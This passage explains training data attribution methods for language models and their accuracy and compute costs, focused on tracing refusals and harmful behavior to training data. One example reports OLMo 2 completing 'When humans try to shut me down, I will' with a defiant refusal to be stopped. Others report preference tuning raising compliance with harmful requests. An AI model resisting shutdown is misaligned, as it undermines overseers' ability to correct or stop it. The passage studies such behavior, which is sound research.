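Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on a tenth of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured the difference by deleting 20 training examples, one at a time. For a small fully connected network, the influence estimates correlated at −0.55 with retraining from the original starting point, at 0.22 with retraining from the finished parameters, and at 0.98 with the PBRF. For a larger network, ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. The low correlations with retraining are imprecise, because there were only 20 deletions and removing one example often changes a network too little to measure well. For another network, LeNet, the estimates correlated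 with the PBRF at 0.93, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.52, and attribution usually relies on the ranking.

They also split the discrepancy with retraining into parts. Most of it arose because the formula describes a model that starts from its finished parameters and stays near them, and because it leaves out the extra progress that further training would make on the other examples. The straight-line approximation and the inexact inversion of the curvature mattered much less when they removed only one example. But the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply when they removed larger shares of the small network's training data, which is consistent with the example of the 100 refusals.

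Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining without an example, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. It may even be preferable for a model that stopped training early, since retraining would mix the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. But a developer who claims that a model refuses because of certain examples usually means that it would have turned out differently without them, and the PBRF is weaker evidence for that claim. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex internal mechanisms and large reorganizations of what a model represents. If some refusals early in training determined which concepts of harm the model formed, influence functions might not reveal it, because they only cover small changes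 around the finished model.

### Inverting the curvature with EK-FAC

For a model with a billion parameters, G has a billion rows and a billion columns. With 10¹⁸ entries, it is too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by approximating the product of its inverse and one gradient at a time, but each product can take thousands of steps, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which George and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces G with matrices small enough to invert.

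EK-FAC first ignores interactions between layers, so G consists of one block per layer, and the software can invert each block separately. The approximation misses cases where a change in one layer would offset a change in another. But it also makes the influence score a sum of one term per layer, so the analyst can see which layers contributed most.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has 10¹² entries. To shrink it further, EK-FAC uses the fact that a weight's gradient on one token is a product of two numbers: the activation entering the weight and the gradient at the output it feeds. Write a for the list of a layer's input activations and g for the list of gradients at its outputs. The block for that layer is approximately

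average of (a aᵀ) ⊗ (g gᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S

where A is the average of a aᵀ and S is the average of g gᵀ. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Two matrices with a million entries each now stand in for one with a trillion. The approximation replaces an average of products with a product of averages, which would be exact if the activations were independent of the gradients. (To compute g, the software samples the next token from the model's own predictions. Using the tokens that actually followed would give a different matrix with less favorable properties.)

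The approximation described so far is K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC improves. Its independence assumption can make its estimate of curvature badly wrong, even for a layer with a single weight. Suppose a and g both equal 1 on the same half of the tokens and 0 on the other half. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g² and gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true average of (ag)² is 0.5. If a were 1 only on the first half and g only on the second, K-FAC would still give 0.25, but the true value would be 0.

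EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and measures the curvature along each one again:

Λᵢ = average of (the gradient's component along direction i)²

This correction needs only one number per weight, or a million for the example layer. It is particularly important in language models, where a weight's gradient on a text is the sum of its gradients on all the tokens, and the tokens are related. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent, then used the full summed gradients to measure Λ. Some error remains because the true directions of curvature may differ from K-FAC's.

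Inversion is now simple. Let V be the query gradient for one layer, arranged in the same rows and columns as the layer's weights, and let Q_A and Q_S hold the eigenvectors of A and S. Then

(G + λI)⁻¹ V ≈ Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ÷ (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ

The software rotates V so that its entries line up with the eigenvectors, divides each entry by its damped curvature, and rotates the result back. It does this once per query, then takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of every candidate training example. This order saves a great deal of computation because there are usually few queries and many candidates. Computing the candidates' gradients then becomes the largest part of the work.

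Grosse and colleagues applied the method only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a language model's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. Bao and colleagues later compared the two kinds of layer and found that the MLP parameters contributed proportionally more to influence estimates. This supports leaving out the attention layers but does not show that the estimates are still reliable for refusals. A refusal may depend on how a model relates a dangerous word to the rest of a request, and the attention layers could hold some of what the model learned about doing this.

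In Grosse and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and far faster. They measured accuracy against the PBRF, so the result shows that EK-FAC inverts the curvature well, but not that removing the highest-ranked text and retraining would have the predicted effect.

### Simpler gradient methods

Several popular methods leave out the Hessian or replace it with something that takes less compute. In an invented model with two parameters, the curvature is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Raising the query requires moving equally along both parameters, so −∇q = (1, 1). Training example A has the loss gradient (10, 0), and example B has (0, 1).

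| Score | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Influence, no damping | 0.1 | 1 |
| Influence, λ = 1 | 0.099 | 0.5 |
| Influence, λ = 100 | 0.05 | 0.0099 |

The dot product makes A ten times as important as B, while the undamped influence function makes B ten times as important as A. The high curvature along the first parameter means that the training data as a whole tightly constrain it, so removing A would barely change it. Heavy damping makes differences in curvature matter less, and the ranking returns to that of the dot product, with A overtaking B at λ = 10. A report of an influence analysis should therefore state the damping as well as the query.

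TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the curvature altogether. When training takes a step on example z with learning rate η, the query changes by roughly −η ∇qᵀ∇L. TracIn adds up these changes over checkpoints saved during training:

TracIn(z) = −(sum over checkpoints c of η_c ∇q(θ_c)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_c))

where η_c is the learning rate at checkpoint c. The sum covers what happened during the steps themselves but not what later training did to their effects. An example gets full credit even if later examples reversed what the model learned from it, or would have taught the model the same thing anyway. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe its connection to removing data as unclear. In their experiments TracIn nevertheless outperformed an EK-FAC influence function on models trained for only three passes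 through the data, though it did worse on models trained close to convergence.

TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) keeps an estimate of the curvature but computes it on compressed gradients:

TRAK(z) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p_z)

Here p_z is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on z, and φ(z) is the gradient of that answer's log-odds, multiplied by a random matrix to shorten it. φ(q) is the query's gradient, likewise compressed, and Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples. The factor (1 − p_z) gives little weight to examples that the model already predicts confidently. TRAK treats the network near its final parameters as a linear model, and the compression loses some detail. To reduce noise, TRAK usually averages over several separately trained models, but training several large language models is impractical. The compressed gradients are small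 enough to store and reuse for new queries.

LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data that Xia and colleagues published in 2024, resembles TracIn but compares only the directions of the gradients:

LESS(z) = sum over checkpoints c of η_c cos(−∇q(θ_c), Γ(z, θ_c))

Γ is the example's gradient after Adam, a widely used training algorithm, has rescaled it for each parameter. LESS therefore accounts for how Adam updates the model, but it ignores the curvature of the loss and the size of the gradients. It also computes gradients only for a small adapter attached to the model, and compresses them.

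Gradient cosine is simpler still, using one checkpoint and no correction for the training algorithm:

cosine(z) = −∇q(θˢ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θˢ) / (‖∇q(θˢ)‖ × ‖∇L(z, θˢ)‖)

Dividing by the lengths of the gradients stops a few unusual examples with very large gradients from filling the top of the list, but it also lets an example with almost no gradient get a perfect score. If the model already predicts a refusal almost perfectly, the refusal's tiny gradient may point in exactly the same direction as the query's, even though training on another copy of the refusal would hardly change the model.

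Paulo and colleagues computed this cosine score from compressed gradients at the last checkpoint. They compared it with EK-FAC by retraining one model without the most influential fifth of the examples and another without the least influential fifth. Across three sets of bad advice, the gap in misalignment between the two retrained models was only slightly larger with EK-FAC than with cosine. Dropping the curvature made little difference in that setting, where each dataset contained only bad advice on one subject. Curvature could matter more for ranking mixed post-training data that includes code, mathematics and refusals.

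### Following the training run

Influence functions, and gradient cosine too, use only the finished model, so they ignore when training used an example and what came after it. An alternative is to treat the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiate through it, which researchers call unrolling. If z has a little extra weight, each step that uses it shifts the parameters slightly. Every later step then modifies that shift, multiplying it by

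I − ηₖHₖ

where ηₖ is the learning rate and Hₖ the Hessian at step k. With a learning rate of 0.1, a shift in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by a tenth at every step, and after 100 steps less than 0.01% of it remains. In a direction with curvature 0.001, about 99% survives. Later training thus erases some of an example's effects and leaves others almost intact. TracIn omits this multiplication.

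Unrolling needs no unique optimum and no convergence, but done exactly it requires the parameters from every step. As of 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no exact application to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, approximates it by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. A segment of K steps at learning rate η then multiplies the example's average gradient, along a direction with curvature σ, by

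(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

For high curvature this is close to 1/σ, as in the undamped influence function. For very low curvature it approaches ηK, because the parameters can move only a limited distance in K steps. The damped multiplier 1/(σ + λ) behaves similarly if λ = 1/(ηK). Damping can therefore be interpreted as reflecting this limit on movement, which suggests a value for λ that the analyst would otherwise have to choose by trial and error. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, λ would be 0.1.

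SOURCE also handles successive training stages. To trace a final behavior to an example from the first of two stages, it computes the example's effect at the end of that stage and multiplies it by exp(−η₂K₂H₂), where the subscript 2 marks the second stage. This factor estimates how much of the effect remains after the second stage. Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula instead relies on an assumed penalty.

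Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on small models, the largest a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and generally found that it predicted the effects of removing data better than TracIn, TRAK or EK-FAC influence functions. Its advantage was clearest on models that hadn't converged and on models trained in two stages. Both conditions are realistic for an assistant, but the two-stage tests used image classifiers. SOURCE needs several checkpoints (six in most of these experiments), the learning rates and the number of steps, but not a record of when training used each example. The compute it needs relative to an EK-FAC influence function grows with the number of checkpoints.

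*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It starts from the gradient of the query at the final parameters and works backward through the training run. At each step, it records how much each example's weight affected the query through that step, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so it saves only some and recomputes the others when needed. For one query, the whole procedure takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model.

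Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and retraining it each time. The correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual changes in test loss was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, the correlations were 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the other methods.

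Part of this gap comes from a change in the task. Most attribution methods estimate an average over possible training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the weights given to the training examples could change the outcome. MAGIC differentiates through that specific run, whereas EK-FAC and TRAK don't account for its particular starting parameters and data order. This helps when investigating a particular released model. But if the question is whether a dataset tends to produce refusals, it is better to average MAGIC's results over several runs, which takes several times the compute.

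MAGIC still makes a straight-line prediction, and its accuracy fell as the share of training data removed rose from 1% toward 20%, so an exact derivative doesn't solve the problem of large groups. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether MAGIC's attributions are valid depends on the training recipe. One workaround is to start the analysis after a few hundred steps of normal training, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

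Each query needs a separate backward pass. This limits safety work less than it may seem to, because an average over 500 harmful requests is a single number and needs only one pass. An analyst who wants separate results for each request could use the methods in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026). These methods run a few passes on chosen combinations of queries and estimate the individual results from them. Chen and colleagues tested them on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

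MAGIC requires access to the training run, including the full training data for the stage under study, the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the exact settings of the training algorithm. An outsider with only the released weights and a set of candidate texts can compute gradient cosine. They can also compute an EK-FAC influence function if they have a representative sample of the training data to estimate the curvature.

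## What attribution costs at scale, and cheaper substitutes

To score a training example against a query, the software needs the example's gradient, and computing gradients is also most of the work in training. An influence analysis of a whole corpus therefore costs about as much as training on that corpus once. A common rule of thumb puts this at 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to run the text forward through the model and 4 to work backward to the gradient. Take, as an illustration, a model with 7 billion parameters and a corpus of 4 trillion tokens:

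6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

If an H100, a common data-center chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the scan takes about 117,000 H100 hours, or about $290,000 at $2.50 an hour. Estimating the curvature takes additional compute, though it needs only a sample of the data. Comparing the gradients with the query adds very little compute, since for a 4,000-token text the comparison takes about 1/12,000 as many operations as computing the gradient.

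Fine-tuning data is far smaller than pretraining data. At the same rates, one pass over 130 million tokens would cost less than $10. The choice of training stage to search can therefore affect the cost much more than the choice of attribution formula.

Storage is a separate problem. At two bytes per number, one gradient of the 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. The corpus contains a billion texts of 4,000 tokens each, so keeping all their gradients would take 14 billion GB. The software has to discard each gradient after using it or compress it heavily. Compressed to 8,192 numbers per text, the gradients take about 16 TB, which fits on a few disks.

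The table prices several ways to reduce the computing bill, under the same assumptions.

| What the software computes | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients for the whole corpus | 117,000 | $290,000 |
| Activations for the whole corpus | 39,000 | $97,000 |
| Gradients for the whole corpus, on a 1-billion-parameter model | 17,000 | $42,000 |
| Gradients for a random 1% of the corpus | 1,170 | $2,900 |
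| Gradients for 10,000 texts chosen by keyword | 1.2 | $3 |

### Searching less, or sharing the search

Keyword filtering reduces computation the most. Analysts usually do it with TF-IDF, a search technique that scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. They keep perhaps the top 10,000 texts and compute gradients only for those. Like Bao and colleagues' similarity filter, this can miss influential texts, in this case those that share few words with the query. It also complicates comparisons between queries, since two refusals may appear to have different origins only because their words matched different texts.

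A random sample avoids this bias. It can show what kinds of text tend to matter, but a 1% sample will miss about 99 of every 100 highly influential texts.

Using a smaller model assumes that it learned the behavior from the same data as the large one. The two models may also show the behavior at different rates. When Xiao and Aranguri attached formatting instructions to harmful requests, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 complied about 25% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version whose training data they traced. A model with one billion parameters might show too little of the behavior to trace.

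Query batching reduces the computation per query without skipping any training text. A training example's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the software can compute it once and compare it with hundreds of queries before discarding it. But each query gradient takes up 14 GB, so hundreds of them are hard to hold in memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the query gradient is a table of 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 approximation replaces it with two thin tables totaling 262,144 numbers, about 64 times fewer. On a model with 52 billion parameters, this compression changed the influence scores very little.

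Batching helps a developer who wants to trace many behaviors at once. An auditor with one question still has to run the full pass over the training data, and has to run it again if the first ranking leads to a better question.

### Storing compressed gradients

A store of compressed training gradients lets the analyst ask new questions later without another pass. LoGra, a method that Choe and colleagues published in 2024, compresses the gradients without ever building them in full. For one layer, the gradient on a text is a sum over its tokens of products g aᵀ of output gradients and input activations. LoGra shortens both lists before multiplying them:

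P (sum over tokens of g aᵀ) Rᵀ = sum over tokens of (P g)(R a)ᵀ

P and R are small fixed matrices. If each reduces 4,096 numbers to 32, the layer's gradient shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to 1,024. The curvature matrix for the compressed gradients is then small enough to invert directly. TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, compresses gradients in a similar way and also rescales them with statistics from the training algorithm.

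Compression adds noise. After random projection to 8,192 numbers, the measured cosine similarity between two unrelated gradients typically differs from zero by about 1/√8192, or 0.011. Among a billion unrelated texts, the largest chance value would be around 0.07, so a text with a true similarity of 0.03 could rank below many unrelated ones. Keeping more numbers reduces the noise but takes more storage. With 1,024 numbers for each of 200 weight matrices, the 16 TB would become about 400 TB.

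*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library, developed mainly at the research group EleutherAI, that supports both approaches. It can write compressed gradients to disk for later queries, or it can stream the training data past a fixed set of queries without compressing the gradients and save only the scores. It can also collect gradients while the model trains, which adds an estimated 17% to the running time. For the 7-billion-parameter illustration, that would cost about $50,000 instead of $290,000. However, those gradients come from the model at each training step, so they suit methods like TracIn better than an influence function, which needs gradients from the finished model.

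Memory also limits the choice of method. On one machine with eight A100 chips, the library could run a plain gradient comparison on a model with 72 billion parameters, but it could run EK-FAC, which also has to store curvature matrices, only on a model with 14 billion. If the developer trained only an adapter, the software needs gradients only for the adapter's parameters, and these gradients are orders of magnitude smaller than those for the full model. An analyst can also attach an adapter to a model that the developer trained in full, but the scores then apply to the adapter's training, not the original run.

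Quirke and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using methods that need less compute. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then retrained it 400 times on altered data and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Compression probably explains part of the gap between EK-FAC and TrackStar, but they also differ in other ways. The team recommends using the method closest to MAGIC that the available compute allows.

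MAGIC itself may be feasible for fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with an adapter on 130 million tokens, most of them from biology texts chosen as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They then used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The model's developers had already filtered its pretraining data for such material, so most of what it knew about the subject probably came from the fine-tuning. The library also offers a version of MAGIC that recomputes fewer intermediate states but needs disk space proportional to the square root of the number of training steps. A run of 10,000 steps would need on the order of 100 saved states.

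### Recovering individual influence from groups

We can measure the effects of overlapping groups of training examples and work out which members caused them, instead of scoring each example separately. Suppose only one of 1,000 examples affects an answer. If we assign each example to a different combination of 10 groups, the groups that have an effect identify the one responsible. This takes 10 measurements instead of 1,000. Laboratories pool blood samples to save tests in a similar way.

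Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, apply this idea to language models. Retraining a model for every group would cost too much, so they leave the model fixed and learn a small correction to its outputs for each group. Training adjusts a correction until the model predicts the group's texts better, and penalizes it for changing predictions on other texts. A further penalty encourages the effects of different groups to add up. To trace an answer, the software applies each correction in turn and records how much the answer's loss changes. It then looks for individual influences w that minimize

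½ ‖y − Mw‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of w)

Here y lists the measured changes, one per group, and M records which examples belong to which group. The first term makes the individual influences add up to the measured group effects. The second term pushes most of the individual influences to zero, which is necessary because there are far more examples than groups.

In their largest experiment, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 groups for about 11.4 million examples. The number of groups needed grows roughly as k × log(n/k), where n is the number of examples and k is the number that matter for one answer. For k = 50 this gives 617, so 1,000 groups could be enough. But if a refusal depends on 10,000 similar examples, the formula gives about 70,000. With only 1,000 groups, the method may then attribute the refusal to a few of those examples when thousands produced it together.

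Dagli and colleagues report that STRIDE took 9.9 hours on a model with 1.38 billion parameters, compared with 52.3 hours for LoGra, a figure they extrapolated from a partial run. They also compared the predicted and measured effects of 256 subsets of the pretraining data. The average rank correlation was 0.17 for STRIDE, 0.11 for LoGra and 0.09 for TF-IDF keyword search. Even STRIDE's correlation is low, so its rankings are better suited to choosing candidates for a retraining test than to supporting a claim about what caused an answer.

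One of their examples shows the danger. OLMo 2 continued the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a defiant refusal to be stopped. The text STRIDE ranked as most influential was a legal guide for federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown. The guide may have contributed something to the sentence, but it seems an unlikely source of the defiance, and the more obvious connection is the word "shutdown".

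### From Concept Influence to a projection

Concept Influence, a method from Kowal and colleagues, traces a direction in the model's activations instead of a particular answer. It takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. On 1,000 training examples, they measured 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence and 1,161 for the ordinary version, excluding the time to estimate and invert the curvature. They then simplified the formula until no gradients remained, and each simplification adds an assumption.

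Start with the concept query, q = v · a(x), for a test prompt x. Let J(x) be the table of how each activation changes with each parameter. The query's gradient is J(x)ᵀv. A training example z has the gradient J(z)ᵀg (leaving out later layers, which can't affect the query), where g is the gradient of its loss with respect to the activations. Dropping the curvature leaves

score(z) = −vᵀ M g, where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ

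The matrix M describes how far a parameter change that moves the activations on the training example also moves them on the test prompt. The next step replaces M with the identity matrix, which assumes that whatever the model learns from the example carries over to the prompt in full:

score(z) ≈ −vᵀ g

The last step is looser. Training moves the activations in the direction −g, roughly away from what the model does now and toward what the training answer would produce. Kowal and colleagues approximate that movement by the difference between two sets of activations:

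projection difference = v · [a(u, y) − a(u, y′)]

Here u is the request in the training example, y is the training answer, and y′ is the model's answer before fine-tuning. An even simpler version, the vector filter, drops the second term and computes v · a(u, y). This filter can give a high score to an answer the model would have written anyway, and the model would learn very little from that answer.

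The projection difference took 142 seconds for the same 1,000 examples, mostly because the model had to write its own answer to every request. The vector filter took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time an influence function needed. A forward pass needs a third of the operations of a full gradient, which accounts for only about a threefold speedup. The rest presumably comes from not having to handle very large gradients, so a better gradient implementation might narrow the gap.

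Replacing M with the identity ignores whether training on one kind of text affects behavior on another, which is the most important question in safety work. The retraining results are consistent with this limitation. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful or wrong, and used each method's scores to decide which examples to remove. Projections beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. On a set of math problems with deliberate mistakes, where the test still measured how "evil" the model's answers were, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

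Across the datasets, training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples from a good ranking could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full set. With insecure code, for example, the full set gave a model with an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while the highest-ranked examples alone gave one that scored about 10.

The vector filter did best on ordinary post-training data. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2 to 3% of them toxic. Full training raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples the filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The fair comparison is with a random 5%, because less training by itself tends to leave a model closer to where it started. The evil scores are low throughout,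 and the result may not hold for a dataset with more harmful content.

Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient methods when the training data and the situation of interest differ a lot, and projections when the two are similar. Because projections use the model as it is before fine-tuning, a developer can also use them to screen a dataset before paying to train on it. A gradient method that needs the fine-tuned model can't do that.

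### Comparing activations across preference pairs

Preference data suits this kind of scoring because each pair already contains two answers to the same request. The software doesn't need to generate a second answer, as the projection difference does. Xiao and Aranguri run both answers through the model saved before preference tuning, average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, and subtract:

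pair vector = a(request, accepted answer) − a(request, rejected answer)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behavior vector, the direction built from harmful and harmless responses.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the behavior vector is (4, 1). In one pair, the accepted answer complies and has activations (5, 3), while the rejected answer refuses and has activations (1, 2). The difference is (4, 1), so the pair scores 1. With the labels reversed, it scores −1. In another pair, both answers comply and differ only in style, with activations (5, 3) and (5, 2). The difference is (0, 1), so the pair scores only 0.24, although both answers are harmful. This makes sense because DPO learns from the contrast within a pair. However, as with gradient cosine, a tiny difference can still get a high score if it points in nearly the same direction as the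 behavior vector.

Several choices affect the ranking. Xiao and Aranguri used layer 20, where adding the behavior vector to the activations changed the model's responses most clearly. When they took the harmful response's activations from the later checkpoint, adding the vector produced harmful answers 19% of the time, compared with 29% when they took all activations from the earlier checkpoint. The approach is specific to training on pairs, and they have not tested it on supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

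The same vectors can help find behaviors that nobody thought to look for. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real users, computed how each response changed between the two checkpoints, and compared these changes with the vectors of random training pairs. Grouping similar prompts and pairs revealed that preference tuning had taught OLMo 2 to put titles in bold, answer greetings at greater length, and comply with more harmful requests. On the newer OLMo 3, the same procedure turned up harmful role-play. The share of harmful answers to the prompts in that group rose from 39% before preference tuning to 70% after. People still have to read each group and decide what it represents, and Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that grouping alone would have identified the effect of the formatting instructions.

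Ranking all 378,341 pairs in the OLMo 2 preference data by activations took 12 H100 hours, or about $30. It also ran on a consumer graphics card in 36 hours for about $10. The team's adaptation of LESS took 128 H100 hours, or $320, and using GPT-5-mini to judge the answers cost $500. The best ranking depended on how many pairs the team then removed.

The $30 leaves out the cost of building the behavior vector. The search for suitable prompts covered 8,000 candidates, with 100 responses to each under four conditions, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. Judging both answers in every training pair took about 757,000 scores and cost $500, so at the same price per score the search for prompts would have cost about $2,100, plus the cost of generating the responses. LESS used the same 150 prompts and so shares this expense. The judge's ranking of the training data needed none of it,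 which would make it the cheapest of the three for a single behavior that is easy to describe. (A smaller search for prompts might have been enough, and would change the comparison.)

Attributing a second behavior takes less compute, because the pair vectors don't depend on the query and can be reused. All 378,341 vectors, at 4,096 numbers each, would fit in about 3 GB, and comparing them with a new behavior vector would take seconds.

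### Matching text, classifiers and judges

OLMoTrace, a tool from AllenAI, finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data. It uses a prebuilt index, so it can search trillions of tokens within seconds. It is useful for checking whether a model copied something or where an unusual phrase occurs in the data. But a match shows only that the model could have learned the phrase from that text, not that removing the text would change the answer.

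Text search is particularly poorly suited to tracing refusals. The sentence "I can't assist with that" probably appears in thousands of training examples, and a list of them would do little to explain why the model refused one request and not another. In preference data, the sentence may be the accepted answer in one pair and the rejected answer in the next. A text search would return both pairs, even though they train the model in opposite directions.

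An attribution method can find a text in the training data without measuring its effect on the model. Dagli and colleagues leaked math test problems into a model's training data, then checked which ones the model had memorized. AirRep, which scores examples with a separately trained text encoder, found 89.8% of the leaked copies for memorized problems and 94.2% for problems the model had not memorized. It was matching identical text, whether or not that text had affected the model. LoGra found 62% of the copies, and LoGra combined with STRIDE found 74%. These methods found fewer copies, but they use the model's own gradients and activations, so they have at least some chance of detecting an effect.

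Text similarity can nevertheless do well. In Dagli and colleagues' test of predicted effects, keyword search scored 0.25 on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe answers. LoGra and LESS scored about the same, while AirRep scored 0.46 and STRIDE 0.40. These figures are rough because the test used only five subsets of the data. On Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, keyword search scored only 0.07 and AirRep 0.23 in a test with 100 subsets.

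Classifiers and language-model judges rate what an example contains. The judge in the OLMo 2 work scored the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and the team ranked the pairs by the difference. This method needs no access to the model's parameters, and the reason for each score is easy to understand. But the ranking would be the same for any model trained on that data, whatever that model had already learned. The method will also miss data that looks harmless but has a harmful effect.

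When the harm is visible in the text, a classifier may be nearly as good as attribution. Quirke and colleagues cite an experiment on emergent misalignment in which filtering by attribution reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, and in some cases more. Attribution is therefore most useful where a classifier has little basis for telling examples apart, as in the career-advice dataset of Paulo and colleagues, which contained only bad advice. A developer who claims that attribution found the harmful data should show that a classifier would not have found it with less compute.

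Judges also become expensive on larger datasets. At the OLMo 2 price of about 0.13 cents per pair, rating a billion pretraining texts would cost about $1.3 million, several times the illustrative price of computing their gradients. A small classifier would be much cheaper.

### Paying for the retraining test

Each of these methods produces a ranking, and testing that ranking requires retraining the model. The activation method took 12 H100 hours on the OLMo 2 preference data, which gives a basis for estimating the cost of retraining. Running text forward through the model takes 2 operations per parameter per token. DPO training takes about 8, including a forward pass through a frozen copy of the model for comparison. Retraining once should therefore take about four times as long, or 48 H100 hours, and cost roughly $120. Xiao and Aranguri's main comparison used 24 altered datasets, so retraining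 on all of them would cost about $2,900 by this estimate. They say they studied only one behavior in depth partly because each test required a full retraining run.

Still, $120 is less than the $320 that the LESS ranking cost, so a developer who has already traced a behavior to post-training data at this scale can hardly say a test was too expensive. For pretraining, however, each retraining run in the 7-billion-parameter illustration would cost another $290,000, and comparing several altered datasets with several random controls would soon cost millions. Researchers therefore test claims about pretraining data on smaller models or shorter training runs, and have to argue that the result carries over.

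For post-training, access is a bigger obstacle than money. The retraining test requires the data, the training code and the checkpoint from just before the stage in question, all of which AllenAI publishes for OLMo. Llama and Qwen come with final weights but without the earlier checkpoints, so, as Quirke and colleagues point out, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves. They can score texts they suspect, but they can't know whether the developer trained on them. If a model is available only through a paid interface, outsiders can't compute gradients or activations. They can have a judge rate public datasets the developer might have used, or ask the developer for the ranking, the list of removed examples and the retraining results.

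## What large studies of pretraining data found

Much of what researchers conclude about pretraining data from influence scores is based on three studies from 2023 and 2024. Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to search pretraining data this way for models with billions of parameters. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare math problems with factual questions. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar and used it to search an entire pretraining corpus for the sources of factual answers.

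| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Text searched | Answers traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion, 52 billion | At least 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens | Assistant replies, facts, math, code, translations, quotations |
| Ruis and colleagues | 7 billion, 35 billion | 5 million documents, 2.5 billion tokens | 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model |
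| Chang and colleagues | 154 million, 1 billion, 8 billion | Up to 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | 5,415 facts |

The teams examined whether a model's answer depends on text that contains the answer or on more generally related text, which bears on whether a refusal would carry over to new situations. None of them set out to explain refusals, and the models they studied are small and old by the standards of 2026.

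### How the teams checked their scores

Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores against the PBRF (a local adjustment of the finished model) instead of retraining. On small networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF better than a plain gradient dot product did. The sequences EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it. The most interesting findings come from the 52-billion-parameter model, but the team didn't run the PBRF check on it and simplified the curvature further to save memory.

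They also traced six famous passages that the assistant could complete, among them part of the Gettysburg Address. The highest-ranked sequences always contained the passage, so the method can find a source when a model has memorized it. The team found no clear case of a copied sentence in the assistant's ordinary replies.

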